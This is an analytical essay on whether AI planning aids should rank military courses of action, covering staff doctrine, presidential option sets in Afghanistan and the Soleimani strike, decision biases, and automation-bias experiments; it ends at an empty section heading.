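# Unranked AI options and the staff's duty to recommend a course of action

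## The staff's duty to recommend a course of action

In a military headquarters, the commander chooses the plan and answers for the result. The staff are the officers who gather information, develop and compare plans, and advise the commander. They include specialists in intelligence, operations, logistics, law and medicine. A course of action, or COA, is one possible way to accomplish a mission, developed in enough detail to compare with others. One might begin as the idea of a night attack through a northern valley, with two battalions forward and a third holding the river crossing. The staff usually develop several COAs and present them to the commander at a meeting called the decision briefing. They also present the staff recommendation, which states the course they prefer and why.

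Developers now build planning aids on language models, which are AI systems that learn from text and can draft plans in response to written requests. The designer of such an aid must decide whether it will recommend one option or offer an unranked option set, which is several alternatives with no stated preference, score or order of merit. The case for leaving out the recommendation rests on two habits of human judgment, anchoring and automation bias. Anchoring is the pull of a first proposal or value on later judgments, so a planner who has just read one proposed attack tends to adjust it instead of starting afresh. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it.

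Military doctrine, the published principles and procedures that armed forces follow, calls for a staff to compare the courses of action and tell the commander which one it prefers. This conflicts with the view of some designers of decision aids that a machine should only list the alternatives, so that people do the weighing themselves. An officer who passes such a list straight to the commander has left the staff's job unfinished, but one who ranks it may unknowingly base the ranking on the order, length or wording of the entries. How serious the conflict is depends on when doctrine calls for a ranking, and from whom.

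### From several courses to one

When the American services plan an operation together, they use the joint planning process, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in *Joint Planning* (JP 5-0). In its seven steps, the staff starts the planning effort, analyses the mission, develops courses of action, analyses them, compares them, obtains the commander's approval of one, and writes the plan or order. The Army's version for its units, the military decision-making process, follows the same basic sequence. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (ATP 5-0.2-1, 2020) explains the middle steps in detail.

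Officers who develop a course begin by assessing the situation, including the relative combat power of the two sides. They generate options, array forces on the map, refine the concept, assign headquarters to control the units, and finish with a sketch and a written statement. Each course then has to pass five tests, which the staff goes on applying as it learns more:

- A feasible course is one the force can carry out with the time, space and resources it has.
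- An acceptable course is worth its cost and risk.
- A suitable course accomplishes the mission within the commander's guidance.
- A complete course covers the whole operation, including who does what, where and when.
- A distinguishable course differs in substance from the others.

The staff rejects a course that fails any of them. This is screening: it removes options without putting the survivors in order.

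Analysis can be as simple as a few senior officers talking through an operation over a map, or as elaborate as a computer simulation. The best-known technique is the war game. To war-game an attack, the officers representing friendly forces describe an action, the intelligence officer responds as the enemy, and the friendly side adjusts. The game's leader then decides the outcome, commonly using a calculator that estimates casualties from each side's combat power, and the next turn begins.

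War-gaming is slow. The U.S. Army allows a moderately trained staff 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting positions, the same for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each further turn. At that rate, war-gaming one course of action for three turns takes two to two and a half hours, and three courses take six to seven and a half. The Army itself warns that a staff with only three hours cannot usefully war-game three courses over several turns. Every additional option, whether a person or an AI produced it, leaves less time for the others.

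The staff then compares the courses of action. It first measures each course separately against evaluation criteria that it recommended and the commander approved, and then weighs the courses' advantages and disadvantages against one another. The Army does not prescribe a technique, so the staff may, for example, write a few sentences on each course or use a scoring matrix. The staff presents the results in the decision briefing. After an update on the enemy, the terrain and the assumptions, the briefers describe each friendly course and what the staff learned from analyzing it. They present the comparison and the recommended course near the end, just before the commander decides.

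### What the staff must recommend, and what the commander may do with it

When the staff compares courses of action, joint doctrine requires it to identify and recommend the acceptable course with the highest probability of success, and to explain why it prefers that course. This requirement appears in a passage of JP 5-0 that the Army War College quotes in its August 2024 campaign planning handbook.

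The wording describes a search for a maximum within limits. Suppose a staff gives a frontal assault an 80 per cent chance of success, an envelopment 70 per cent and a siege 55 per cent. (The figures are invented; real staffs seldom have anything so exact.) If the assault would cause more deaths than the commander will accept, the staff recommends the envelopment. An aid that drops the assault and lists the envelopment and the siege without ranking them applies the limit but leaves the reader to find the best course within it.

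The recommendation does not settle the matter. Under JP 5-0 the commander has six possible responses:

- accept the recommendation as presented;
- accept the recommended course with modifications;
- select a different course from the one the staff recommended;
- combine courses to make a new one;
- reject all of them and send the staff back to develop new courses or analyse the mission again;
- defer the decision and consult selected staff officers or commanders first.

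Only the first of these responses simply accepts the recommendation. On paper, then, the commander can do more than ratify what the staff recommends, and a designer who worries about people adopting a machine's answer might cite this list as the human equivalent of a safeguard. But a list of permitted responses is not evidence that commanders use them. A commander who hears one course praised at the end of a long briefing is open to anchoring too, and being free to choose another course does not by itself weaken that effect.

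Joint doctrine also makes an exception for courses that serve significantly different options. Two ways of seizing the same port have a common purpose, so a staff can ask which is more likely to work with tolerable losses. A naval show of force and the seizure of a port have different purposes, and a staff that scored them on one set of criteria would be choosing between policies while appearing to choose between methods. Alternatives with different purposes are most likely to arise when officers prepare options for civilian leaders. For designers of decision aids, this narrow exception shows that American doctrine does not treat every set of alternatives as having a single best choice, but it does not justify an aid that leaves five ways of crossing the same river unranked.

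### Why the ranking comes late

Before a war game begins, its leader explains the rules to the staff. Under the U.S. Army's rules, officers must not let personalities, or a sense of what the commander wants, influence the analysis. They must not draw premature conclusions and then gather facts to support them, or defend a course of action because they developed it. They record advantages and disadvantages as these emerge, and avoid comparing courses with each other because comparison is a separate step.

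These rules address much the same danger that worries the designers of unranked aids. An officer who has already decided that the envelopment is best will play the siege half-heartedly, and the war game will then seem to confirm the choice. Delaying the comparison gives officers a chance to improve each course first. The Army treats that improvement as the aim of the war game, which is meant to synchronise the force's actions in time, space and purpose. It also warns officers not to call a course infeasible over a minor issue before making a reasonable effort to fix it.

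So an unranked option set follows doctrine until the comparison step and conflicts with it from then on. A language model that drafts four courses of action without stating a preference has given the staff its material in the proper form. If the model added "the second is strongest," it would break the spirit of the Army's rule by judging the courses a step or two too early.

The manual separates wargaming from comparison more cleanly than officers can in practice. The same people usually develop the courses of action, wargame them and compare them, and the Army recommends this continuity. As they wargame, they write down strengths and weaknesses, which they could use to rank the courses. A rule against comparing aloud cannot stop an officer from silently forming a favourite, but it can keep that favourite out of the discussion for some hours. This may help a good deal, but it would take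 experiments to show how much, and the Army's guide offers none.

The Army's worked example of evaluation criteria places them in mission analysis, before the staff has developed any course of action. Setting the criteria this early also makes it harder for officers to choose ones that favor a plan they already like. When an AI supplies an unranked list of options, this protection remains only if the staff writes its criteria before reading the list.

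### NATO's version

NATO replaced its planning manual in June 2026, and the new edition, *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (AJP-5, Edition B), keeps the staff's duty to recommend a course of action. A joint operations planning group gathers the advantages and disadvantages of each course, measures the courses against the commander's selection criteria, rates how well each performed against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses, and updates the risk assessment. The same criteria and weights should apply to every course. The planners then "prioritise and recommend" the course with the highest probability of mission success, within the commander's attitude to risk and the acceptable human, material and financial costs.

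That is nearly the American formula, with one addition that matters for unranked lists. Before the commander's decision can begin, NATO expects the planners to have ready a set of prioritised courses, a recommended course and the rationale for selecting it. Under American joint doctrine, the staff gives its first choice. NATO also expects the whole set to be in order of priority, so a staff that recommended one course and left the others unranked would meet the American requirement but not NATO's.

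Under the NATO text, the commander can accept a course of action (COA) in full, accept one with modifications, merge two or more, or order work on a new one. The list does not include deferral or an explicit right to prefer a course other than the recommended one, though "accept a COA" is loose enough to include the latter. The commander also has an obligation to the staff, and should explain the reasons for the decision, including the acceptance of risks, when taking it.

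Like the Americans, NATO's planners use analysis to inform the choice of a course of action, not to make it. Officers should treat the results of a war game as data points that show risks and opportunities, not as validating or invalidating a course.

Britain uses the same text. Edition B has been on the government's web page, *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations (AJP-5)* (2019), since 19 June 2026, and the government says it will publish a further version with UK national elements.

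### Completed staff work

By the 1940s, American and Canadian officers were describing the staff's duty in a memorandum that armed forces and civilian offices have copied ever since. The memorandum defines "completed staff work" as a staff officer's study of a problem and presentation of a solution in such a form that the chief, in the usual wording, has only to approve or disapprove.

Nobody seems to know for certain who wrote the text that one blog reprints as *Completed Staff Work*. The blog attributes it either to the Provost Marshal General of the U.S. Army, the head of its military police, in January 1942, or to Brigadier G.E.R. Smith of the Canadian Army. Smith is supposed to have issued it in 1943 as Deputy Director of Supplies and Transport in the First Canadian Army. The blogger calls the original source unclear, and without a primary copy the date and authorship should be treated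 as unsettled.

The memorandum is stricter than present doctrine. It called for a single solution and left the chief two responses, whereas a staff today presents several developed courses of action along with its preference, and a joint commander has six responses. Modern doctrine has therefore moved part of the way from a single answer towards a set of options. It has kept the 1940s view that a staff officer who hands over a problem and its alternatives, with no opinion about them, has not finished the job.

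### The reasons for the duty

The most obvious reason for the staff to recommend a course of action is to save the commander time. A staff may spend a working day on three courses and then present the result in one briefing, which NATO wants to be short but detailed enough to bring out the main points. A commander who received only the courses would have to repeat the comparison with less time and less knowledge of the details. This is a good argument for giving the commander the staff's comparison, but a weaker one for adding a recommendation, since a clear account of each course's advantages and disadvantages would also save the commander most of that work.

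The staff's expertise is another reason for it to recommend a course, though this reason has a similar limit. During analysis, the logistics officer compares what each course needs with the supplies available, the surgeon and the personnel section estimate casualties, the signal officer checks whether communications will hold, and the legal adviser examines the rules of engagement. The operations officer may prefer a course that the logistics officer ranks last. To agree on a recommendation, the specialists have to decide how much a fuel shortage should count against a faster advance, and they can judge this better together than the commander can alone. But their expertise can't settle how to weigh speed against casualties, because that depends on how much risk the commander will accept. This is why the commander approves the criteria and why the U.S. Army describes a decision matrix as a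 starting point for dialogue.

Accountability is a stronger reason for the staff to recommend a course. Suppose a staff lists four courses, the commander picks one and the attack fails. The officers can say afterwards that a better course was on the list. Had they recommended one, they would have put their judgment and reasons on record, where others could examine them and events could prove them wrong. A recommendation also clarifies the commander's part, because the commander either adopts the staff's reasons or departs from specific advice. Under NATO's text, the commander should explain the choice in either case. The commander remains responsible for the decision, but the recommendation makes the staff responsible for their advice.

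But a recommendation can also blur responsibility. The commander can hide behind the staff ("they all preferred it"), and the staff can recommend what they guess the commander already wants. The Army warns war-gamers about the second problem, which suggests that its doctrine writers know it well. Still, the remedy for a recommendation made in bad faith is to scrutinise its reasons, and an unranked list gives no reasons for preferring one option over another.

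The duty to recommend also brings disagreement into the open. An officer can let a list of four courses pass without objection because it commits nobody to anything, but an officer who thinks a recommendation is wrong has a reason to say so. In the U.S. Army, if the staff cannot agree, the chief of staff or the executive officer, the commander's senior coordinating officers, decides which course to recommend. If significant disagreement exists, the staff should inform the commander and discuss it. But the duty can also hide disagreement. NATO's planners bring the commander a *coordinated* recommendation, and coordination can weaken or remove a minority view before the briefing starts. An unranked list would at least present the minority's course on equal terms with the others.

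Time and expertise mostly justify a good comparison of the options. The reasons for asking officers to commit to a preference are accountability and open dissent, which apply because officers are people who can answer for an opinion or object to one.

### Whether the duty binds the tools as well

"Duty" needs some qualification, because doctrine has less force than an order. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home*, the public entry page to their library, joint doctrine is official advice, and the commander's judgment is paramount in all situations. NATO similarly distinguishes its planning policy, which is prescriptive, from its doctrine, which is descriptive. A commander could therefore ask to hear the courses of action without a recommendation, and the staff could properly comply. But the staff is not free to omit the recommendation on its own initiative, because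 the process leads everyone to expect one unless the commander asks for something else.

The editions matter here too, since none of the American texts is new. The Simons Center's *Joint Publication 5-0 updated* records the revision of JP 5-0 in December 2020, the same month the Army issued its staff guide. Only holders of a military access card can see the full list of joint publications, so the public cannot use it to check whether a later edition has replaced that one. The Army's main planning manual, FM 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), took over the planning chapters of a 2014 manual and has since had a first set of changes. *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* (Stenson, 2022), written for the Army, reports that FM 5-0 was intended as a dedicated planning manual and that the military decision-making process was moved into it. Unofficial websites mention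 a November 2024 edition, but this is unconfirmed. The staff guide is thus older than the manual to which it is now subordinate, and its details carry less authority than the broad sequence of steps, which all these texts share.

In every case the duty falls to a person or a group of people. The staff identifies its preferred course, the chief of staff breaks a deadlock, and the planning group prioritises and recommends. In the Army's account of analysis, comparison and approval, computers serve as displays, simulations and calculators. A simulation provides "quantitative data to inform decision making", and after the combat-power calculator produces its estimate, leaders still apply their own judgment to morale and other factors it leaves out. On this reading, a tool is an input to the staff's work and has no duty to the commander, so a language model that lists courses without ranking them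 breaks no rule.

One could object that the reading is too literal. Doctrine writers in 2020 had calculators in view, and a system that drafts whole courses of action, as officers used to do, should perhaps also take on the staff's duty to recommend one. But only some of the reasons for that duty apply to a machine. Its ranking could save the commander time and, if accurate enough, contribute something like expertise. However, the machine could not stake a professional reputation on its advice or be held to account for it. Its ranking also would not necessarily draw out dissent, and may silence it if automation bias is at work. The strongest reasons for requiring a recommendation therefore apply to officers rather than to the system.

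The effect of an unranked set on the staff's duty depends on when it arrives and who receives it. If officers receive it while they are developing courses of action, they can screen, war-game and rank the options by their own criteria, and the commander still gets a recommendation from people who have done the work. If it arrives at the comparison step, an hour before the briefing, the staff must still recommend a course but has had little time to form a preference, so its recommendation may follow the order in which the courses are listed. The conflict is sharpest when the system sends the list directly to the commander, because the aid has no duty to recommend a course and the staff has had no chance to do so. The commander then sees the options without anyone's judgment of them.

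## Military options put before presidents

A president choosing among military plans depends on the officials who decided which plans to include. In 2009 President Barack Obama complained that the four options he was given for the war in Afghanistan were effectively one. In January 2020 President Donald Trump ordered the killing of an Iranian general, and the press reported that officials had included the strike mainly to make their other proposals look moderate.

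### Afghanistan, 2009

General Stanley McChrystal took command of the American and NATO forces in Afghanistan in June 2009. Defense Secretary Robert Gates had given him 60 days to assess the war and say what he needed. *Resourcing General McChrystal's Counterinsurgency Campaign* (Brand, 2013) describes how a small team of planners calculated how many extra troops he needed. They applied theories of counterinsurgency, the fight against an armed uprising, to Afghan conditions and arrived at about 40,000. A separate estimate, based on field commanders' views, was about 45,000. Brand, the command's historian, thinks the two results seemed to validate each other. But McChrystal and his deputy heavily influenced the second, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. McChrystal asked for about 43,000 more troops.

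The general's request offered a range of options and one specific recommendation, according to the Pentagon press secretary, cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *High end of troop request for Afghanistan*. ABC News' *The President's 3 Options on Afghanistan Troops* lists the options as no more troops, 40,000, or far more than 40,000, with the general recommending the "middle" one as the minimum for a chance of success. The Progressive Policy Institute quotes a New York Times passage in which the low option was 10,000, and some in the White House were surprised to find nothing between that and 40,000. One senior official asked why there was no option for 25,000, then answered his own question: "It would have been too tempting." The official, who was anonymous, was guessing at the planners' motive, and they may have had a better reason.

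The Los Angeles Times reported in *Obama asks military for options* that Obama had asked the Joint Chiefs for more options, apparently in search of a compromise. On 11 November Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, presented four. The table follows *Obama's Wars* (2010), in which the journalist Bob Woodward reconstructed the meeting from notes and interviews.

| Extra troops | What the option contained | Objection at the meeting |
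|---|---|---|
| 85,000 | The largest force, closest to a fully resourced counterinsurgency | Mullen said the troops were not available |
| 40,000 | McChrystal's preferred force for protecting the population | Obama said it would arrive too slowly and stay too long |
| 30,000 to 35,000 | Three brigades, with a decision on a fourth in December 2010 | Obama said it was the 40,000 option without its last brigade, and McChrystal agreed |
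| 20,000 | Two brigades to disrupt the Taliban and train Afghan forces | Gates and the generals said it could not accomplish the mission |

Obama told them, "You have essentially given me one option." Mullen answered that they had tried to present a range but believed McChrystal's option was the best. Obama pressed him on how little the options differed, and after a long pause Mullen conceded the point.

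The tests a staff applies to its own courses of action would have supported the president. The largest option was not feasible. The option of 30,000 to 35,000 troops was barely distinguishable from the next larger one, and the smallest was unsuitable if the generals were right about the mission. Screening would have left only McChrystal's recommendation, and a shorter list would at least have made that clear.

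The generals' case against the smallest option was open to question. They cited a war game that Woodward describes as mostly a discussion, and Vice President Joe Biden later told Obama that their claims about it were worthless. Obama told Woodward that he had not based his decisions on any particular war game.

Obama announced on 1 December that he would send 30,000 troops. Two days earlier, according to a New York Times account quoted in The Nation's *Exit*, he had told his advisers that the troops would go as quickly as possible and begin to withdraw in July 2011, at a pace that depended on conditions. Mullen and General David Petraeus, who oversaw American forces across the region, both said they supported him. Obama acknowledged to Woodward that he had helped design this option. The number was within the Pentagon's range, and Brand observes that McChrystal got most of what he asked for.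 But the plan Obama had rejected was much slower, with the force taking about 15 months to arrive and six years to shrink back to the existing 68,000.

### The military's side

Brand's account makes deliberate pressure on the president look less likely. McChrystal restricted the troop calculation to a few planners because he feared that a leak would look like a field commander publicly pushing the commander in chief. There were leaks anyway, and the White House suspected the military of trying to corner Obama. The National Interest's *How Washington Broke Robert Gates* calls that suspicion not unreasonable. Gates wrote in his memoir, excerpted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Robert Gates memoir*, that the size of the troop request had surprised him too.

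Civilians also helped write the list of options. Gates had proposed the 30,000 to 35,000 option, and the 20,000 option came from Biden and General James Cartwright, Mullen's deputy. *The Process Is Working* (2021), a reply to Brooks, Golby and Urben, three critics of the military, objects that they leave out the Pentagon's civilian leaders when they describe Obama as boxed in. A commentator in Small Wars Journal blames any narrowness in the options on the national security adviser, Gates, Mullen and Obama himself, arguing that a president who takes all his military advice from supporters of one strategy should expect options that fit it.

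Woodward's book also calls for some caution because most of his sources spoke anonymously. Brookings' *An Obama Story Bob Woodward Doesn't Tell* calls his books well-informed "political soap opera". Reports at the time differed on what the options were, and the Los Angeles Times' *Obama, war council to review Afghanistan troop options* (2009) put the lowest at fewer than 10,000 troops. There is better evidence that people disputed whether the choices were real than that anyone intended to rig them.

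### How an extreme option can help the middle one

The compromise effect is the gain in support that an option gets from becoming the middle one. In an invented example, 100 officials split evenly between sending 20,000 troops and sending 40,000. Someone then adds an option of 85,000. Now 30 officials choose 20,000, 60 choose 40,000 and 10 choose 85,000. Support for sending 40,000 has risen from 50 to 60 because it is now the middle option, although the plan itself has not changed.

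McChrystal's original request followed this pattern, and the 85,000-troop option could have had the same influence in November even though nobody could carry it out. But an honest planner might also include that option. McChrystal told the meeting that 40,000 troops would not fully resource a counterinsurgency, and a president who never sees the full requirement cannot judge how much risk comes with sending fewer troops.

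Critics also disagree about which option the list favoured. A writer for Common Dreams (2009) argued that Gates and his allies had arranged the options to favour about 30,000 troops, the middle of a range from 20,000 to 40,000. That argument depends on excluding the unavailable 85,000 option, which makes 40,000 look more moderate if it is included. Almost any list of troop numbers has a middle option, so choosing it is poor evidence of manipulation by itself.

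### The Soleimani strike, 2020

In late December 2019, after an Iranian-backed militia attacked an American base in Iraq, the Pentagon offered Trump several responses. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, lists strikes on Iranian ships, on missile facilities and on militia groups in Iraq, and killing Qassem Soleimani, who commanded the Quds Force, the branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that operates abroad.

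According to the Times report, which Firstpost carried, military officials considered killing Soleimani the most extreme option and did not expect Trump to choose it. The report adds that since 2001 Pentagon officials have often given presidents unlikely options to make the others more palatable. On 28 December Trump rejected the killing and authorised strikes on the militia, which The Week says killed about two dozen people. Supporters of the militia then stormed the outer perimeter of the American embassy in Baghdad. Trump grew angrier as he watched the footage, and on 2 January he chose the option he had rejected. A drone strike killed Soleimani at Baghdad airport.

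Several outlets repeated the claim about the officials' motive, but Business Insider and The Week both credit the Times, so their agreement adds little evidence. Al-Monitor's *Pentagon pushed back internally on strike against Iranian military leader* (2020), however, reports that Pentagon officials were split over the strike in the days before Trump's order, which suggests some of them took it seriously as a plan. Both accounts could be true if officials added the option as a foil and began to argue about it only when the president showed interest.

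If the officials did intend the killing as a foil, it may have worked on 28 December, when Trump picked a milder response, though he might have done so anyway. Including it certainly left the killing available to him when his mood changed. Friend, Karlin and Schulman (2020), in *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?*, argue that bad military options should not reach any president's desk. The stricter screening they propose would have prevented this outcome, but it would also give more power to whoever decides which options are bad.

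### Decoys

The officials' supposed tactic resembles the decoy effect, in which an option gains support when someone adds a clearly worse version of it. For example, a president might have to choose between a fast attack that would take three days and cause 100 casualties and a slow one that would take six days and cause 40. A planner then adds a third attack that would take seven days and cause 50 casualties. It is worse than the slow attack in both respects, but would still cause fewer casualties than the fast one. Adding it may make the slow attack more attractive.

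Psychologists have tested this mainly on shoppers. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which people chose between six dollars and a nice pen. In the first group, 64 per cent took the money and 36 per cent took the pen. When a second group could also choose a plain pen, only 2 per cent took it, but the nice pen's share rose to 46 per cent and the money's fell to 52.

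That result breaks a basic rule of rational choice called regularity. If C is a set of options and C′ is the same set with something added, then for any option i in the original set

P(i | C′) ≤ P(i | C).

Adding a new option may reduce support for the existing ones but should never increase it. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* credits Huber, Payne and Puto with first showing that adding a decoy can violate this rule.

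Later work has made the effect look less dependable. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* cites over 30 years of supporting research, some of it on animals and slime mould, but notes that Frederick, Lee and Baskin, and separately Yang and Lynn, have questioned how robust the effect is among consumers. In one experiment in *Attraction to similar options*, 38 people chose the target option, the one the decoy was meant to help, 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Only seven of them differed reliably from chance, and two of those chose the target less often than chance. A planner could not rely on a decoy to steer one particular president.

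The effect seems to occur in some form outside the laboratory. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* found that British wine buyers favoured bottles that were both better and cheaper than the others on offer, and that frequent buyers showed far less of this bias. Experience may therefore protect people from it, but few presidents get much practice at making decisions about war.

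The Soleimani option is closer to an example of the compromise effect than to a strict decoy. A decoy is worse than its neighbour in every respect, which is why almost nobody chose the plain pen. Killing Soleimani promised a heavier blow at a higher risk, so a president who wanted the heavier blow had a reason to choose it. The compromise effect carries a danger that a true decoy does not, because the extreme option has to appeal to someone.

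### Options or a recommendation

A headquarters staff owes its commander a recommendation, but whether senior officers owe one to civilian leaders is disputed. *Best Military Advice* defends the traditional view that they should offer their best professional judgment. According to the Niskanen Center's summary, Golby and Karlin object that "best military advice" implies that military views are superior to civilian ones, turns a recommendation into an ultimatum and narrows civilians' options.

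Much of the disagreement is about whether military judgment can be separated from politics. The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017) contrasts Samuel Huntington, who wanted officers to decide how to achieve the objectives that civilians set, with Morris Janowitz, who replied that the military and political spheres overlap. If Huntington is right, an officer can recommend a method without choosing a policy. The Afghan review fits Janowitz's view better, since the number of troops depended on whether the aim was to protect the population or merely disrupt the Taliban.

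Civilians expect several options quickly, but officers learn to give advice after detailed planning, for which they need the president's guidance. The president cannot give good guidance without knowing what each option would require. *Mending the Broken Dialogue* treats this circular problem as a permanent feature of the relationship between civilians and officers.

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs under Trump, has come close to the unranked approach. *Balancing act* (Bertrand, Cohen and Britzky, 2026) reports on his advice before the war with Iran. His spokesman said that Caine provides a full range of options, with the risks and secondary effects of each, and "does not advocate for a single course of action". His supporters think a chairman should do exactly this, because the president decides policy. A source familiar with his dealings with Trump said Caine was "pulling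 punches", which the spokesman denied.

When an adviser states no preference, the decision-maker may attribute one to him, as Trump did with Caine. In meetings at the Pentagon, Caine had raised concerns about the scale of an attack and the possible American casualties, but Trump told the public that in Caine's opinion a war with Iran would be "something easily won". Cohen reports in *Trump's top general is 'looking for an off-ramp' from Iran war* that after the war began, Caine privately told other advisers that the United States needed a way out.

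Both sides of this dispute focus mainly on what officers say about the options, but the selection of those options has already limited the president's choice. Obama had to help design a plan because none of the four suited him, and Trump could return to the Soleimani strike because officials had offered it to him. Removing the recommendation from either list would not have reduced that influence. It might also have made the influence harder to notice. Because Obama knew that the generals wanted 40,000 troops, he could ask whether they had built the other options around that number.

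## Experiments comparing full lists, short lists and single recommendations

A general with a favourite plan cannot forget it before briefing a president, but the designer of a decision aid can choose how much of a machine's ranking the user sees. Engineers have had a vocabulary for that choice since the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and how the degree of automation affects the work. Their report gave rise to a ten-level scale, which runs from a person working unaided to a computer that acts alone. In the wording that later researchers usually cite, three of the lower levels cover the choice facing the designer of a planning aid:

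- At level 2, the computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
- At level 3, it narrows them to a few.
- At level 4, it suggests one.

The person still decides at all three levels. From level 5 upwards, the computer also carries out the action, though at level 5 it needs the person's approval.

The scale measures how many alternatives are offered but not how they are ordered. A complete list of targets sorted from best to worst belongs at level 2, although its first entry amounts to a recommendation. An experiment that compares the levels therefore tests unranked lists only if the experimenters also removed any ranking.

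### Lists in a targeting task

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, had 18 people use an automated aid to choose which weapons should engage which targets. One version of the aid only supplied information. The other three gave a full list of possible engagements, a short list or a single recommendation. The aid was right 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other.

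When the aid was right, people decided faster than without it. When it was wrong in the 80 per cent condition, the full list, the short list and the single recommendation all reduced accuracy more than the information-only version did. In the 60 per cent condition, errors in the information also hurt performance.

A complete list in arbitrary order always contains the right answer and favours no option, so it cannot contain wrong advice. To make the full list unreliable, the experimenters must have sorted it by merit, marked an entry or left out the right answer. They most likely sorted it, so the experiment probably compared ranked lists of different lengths rather than testing an unranked option set. If so, a bad ranking did harm even when every alternative was visible.

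A short list also conveys a judgment, even in random order. Suppose an officer can pair any of three enemy units with any of six artillery units, which makes 18 possible engagements. If an aid shows only three engagements, the list implies that the aid rated the other 15 lower. Whether this helps depends on how often the best engagement is among the three. Suppose the aid's first choice is best 75 per cent of the time and its top three include the best 95 per cent of the time (invented figures). An officer given the three unranked would have to pick the best one in 79 per cent of the cases where it was present to match an officer who always followed the first choice.

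Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) give fuller figures for the single recommendation in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*. They tested 100 adults aged 18 to 28 on a simulated military task with the same three enemy and six artillery units. Participants had ten seconds to identify the most dangerous enemy and the right artillery unit to engage it, following fixed rules about distance. The aid displayed one pairing, which participants could check by clicking a button to see the distances.

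Each person did 50 trials alone, 50 with an aid that was always right, and 200 with one that was right 80 per cent of the time. The experimenters chose two groups of 50 people with different variants of a gene that affects brain chemistry. Averaged over both groups, people chose correctly in 83 per cent of trials when alone, 94 per cent with the perfect aid and 89 per cent with the imperfect one. They also decided faster with either aid.

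People were more accurate overall with the aid, even though it was wrong one time in five. Some of the gain may come from practice, because everyone did the unaided trials first. When the advice was wrong, however, accuracy fell and decisions slowed. One of the two genetic groups performed better on those trials, and its members had checked the recommendation more often. This fits the idea that checking protects people from bad advice, though the experiment did not assign anyone to check more.

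### Thirty pilots and a bad route

Choosing a pair of units in ten seconds is a long way from planning an operation. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, used a task closer to a staff's work, in which someone has to build a plan, compare it with others and allow for an uncertain future. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, had to reroute aircraft around bad weather. The experimenters randomly gave ten pilots each of three tools:

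- The sketching tool let the pilot draw a route from point to point on a map. The computer then filled in the altitudes, fuel and arrival time.
- The constraint tool could also search for a route. The pilot set the worst turbulence and rain that he would accept, and the computer found the shortest route within those limits.
- The automatic tool had both of these functions, but it also proposed a route as soon as the problem appeared. The proposal avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

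All 30 pilots worked through the same four problems. In the second, the computer's search clearly helped. A line of storms blocked the way from Oakland to Joliet, and pilots could go around it to the north with a tailwind or to the south with a headwind. Four of the ten pilots with the sketching tool went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel. Three of the pilots with the sketching tool had never looked at the winds. All ten pilots with the automatic tool went north, as did nine of the ten with the constraint tool.

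The third problem, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, exposed a flaw in the computer's search, which treated the weather forecast as certain. When set to avoid all turbulence and rain, the computer proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe thunderstorms, but the storms could have grown and closed the gap. A western route was better, but the computer would offer it only if the pilot accepted light turbulence and rain.

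One of the ten pilots with the sketching tool chose the eastern route, compared with three of the ten with the constraint tool and four of the ten with the automatic tool. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for these small numbers. If five of the 20 pilots with the sketching and automatic tools would have flown east whichever tool they had, chance would split them four to one or more unevenly between the two groups about 30 per cent of the time. The counts suggest that the proposal did harm, but they do not establish it.

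The pilots' behaviour is more informative than the counts. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic tool worked out routes on both sides of the weather, more than in either of the other groups, so they did not simply accept what it showed them. Several of them built the western route, noticed moderate turbulence near its end, rejected it for that one fault and fell back on the computer's proposal, which they had not examined as closely. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

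Staff officers can likewise develop a second course of action, compare it with the machine's and still favour the machine's, if they treat it as the default unless their own proves better. Applying the same criteria to every course, as NATO requires, is a direct remedy. But working without a proposal did not protect the pilots from poor choices either. The sketcher who flew east chose one leg at a time, so he never compared the whole route with the western one. Another sketcher went all the way round the storms to the east and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed.

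### Finished plans and the work of making them

An unranked list removes the recommendation, but its user still receives finished plans. The first flight-planning problem suggests that seeing a finished plan affects which one people choose. All 30 pilots went north of a storm near the start of a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. Nine of the ten with the constraint tool and nine of the ten with the automatic tool took the computer's route, which passed close to the storm. Of the ten who sketched their own routes, only two drew that one, and six stayed farther north.

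Layton and colleagues reject "overreliance" as a shallow explanation. Pilots who sketched their own routes had to zoom in to draw the next leg, and there they could see how close the shorter path came to the storm. That led them to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Of the 20 pilots whose tools could search for routes, 18 looked at a complete route on the national map, thought it looked fine and were never led to ask that question.

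Both routes were reasonable in this case, so the extra caution was not clearly an improvement. But the mechanism would also apply to lists. A staff that receives four complete, unranked courses of action from a language model may miss the weak point in each because nobody had to work through the river crossing or the fuel supply. War-gaming can restore some of that work. Without it, hiding the ranking might change which plan the officers pick but not help them understand any of the plans better.

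Layton and his colleagues suggested that the computer show the best route of each kind, such as one north and one south of a storm, and let the pilot evaluate them, which is close to offering an unranked option set. They thought that having to choose might make people look at the critical data, but they called this speculation and did not test it. They also warned that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and overlook a better one. Their automatic tool displayed the original route beside the proposal, but it labelled one of them as the computer's suggestion. They did not test the same routes without the label, though experiments in medicine and image labelling have come closer to making that comparison.

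### When a recommendation pays

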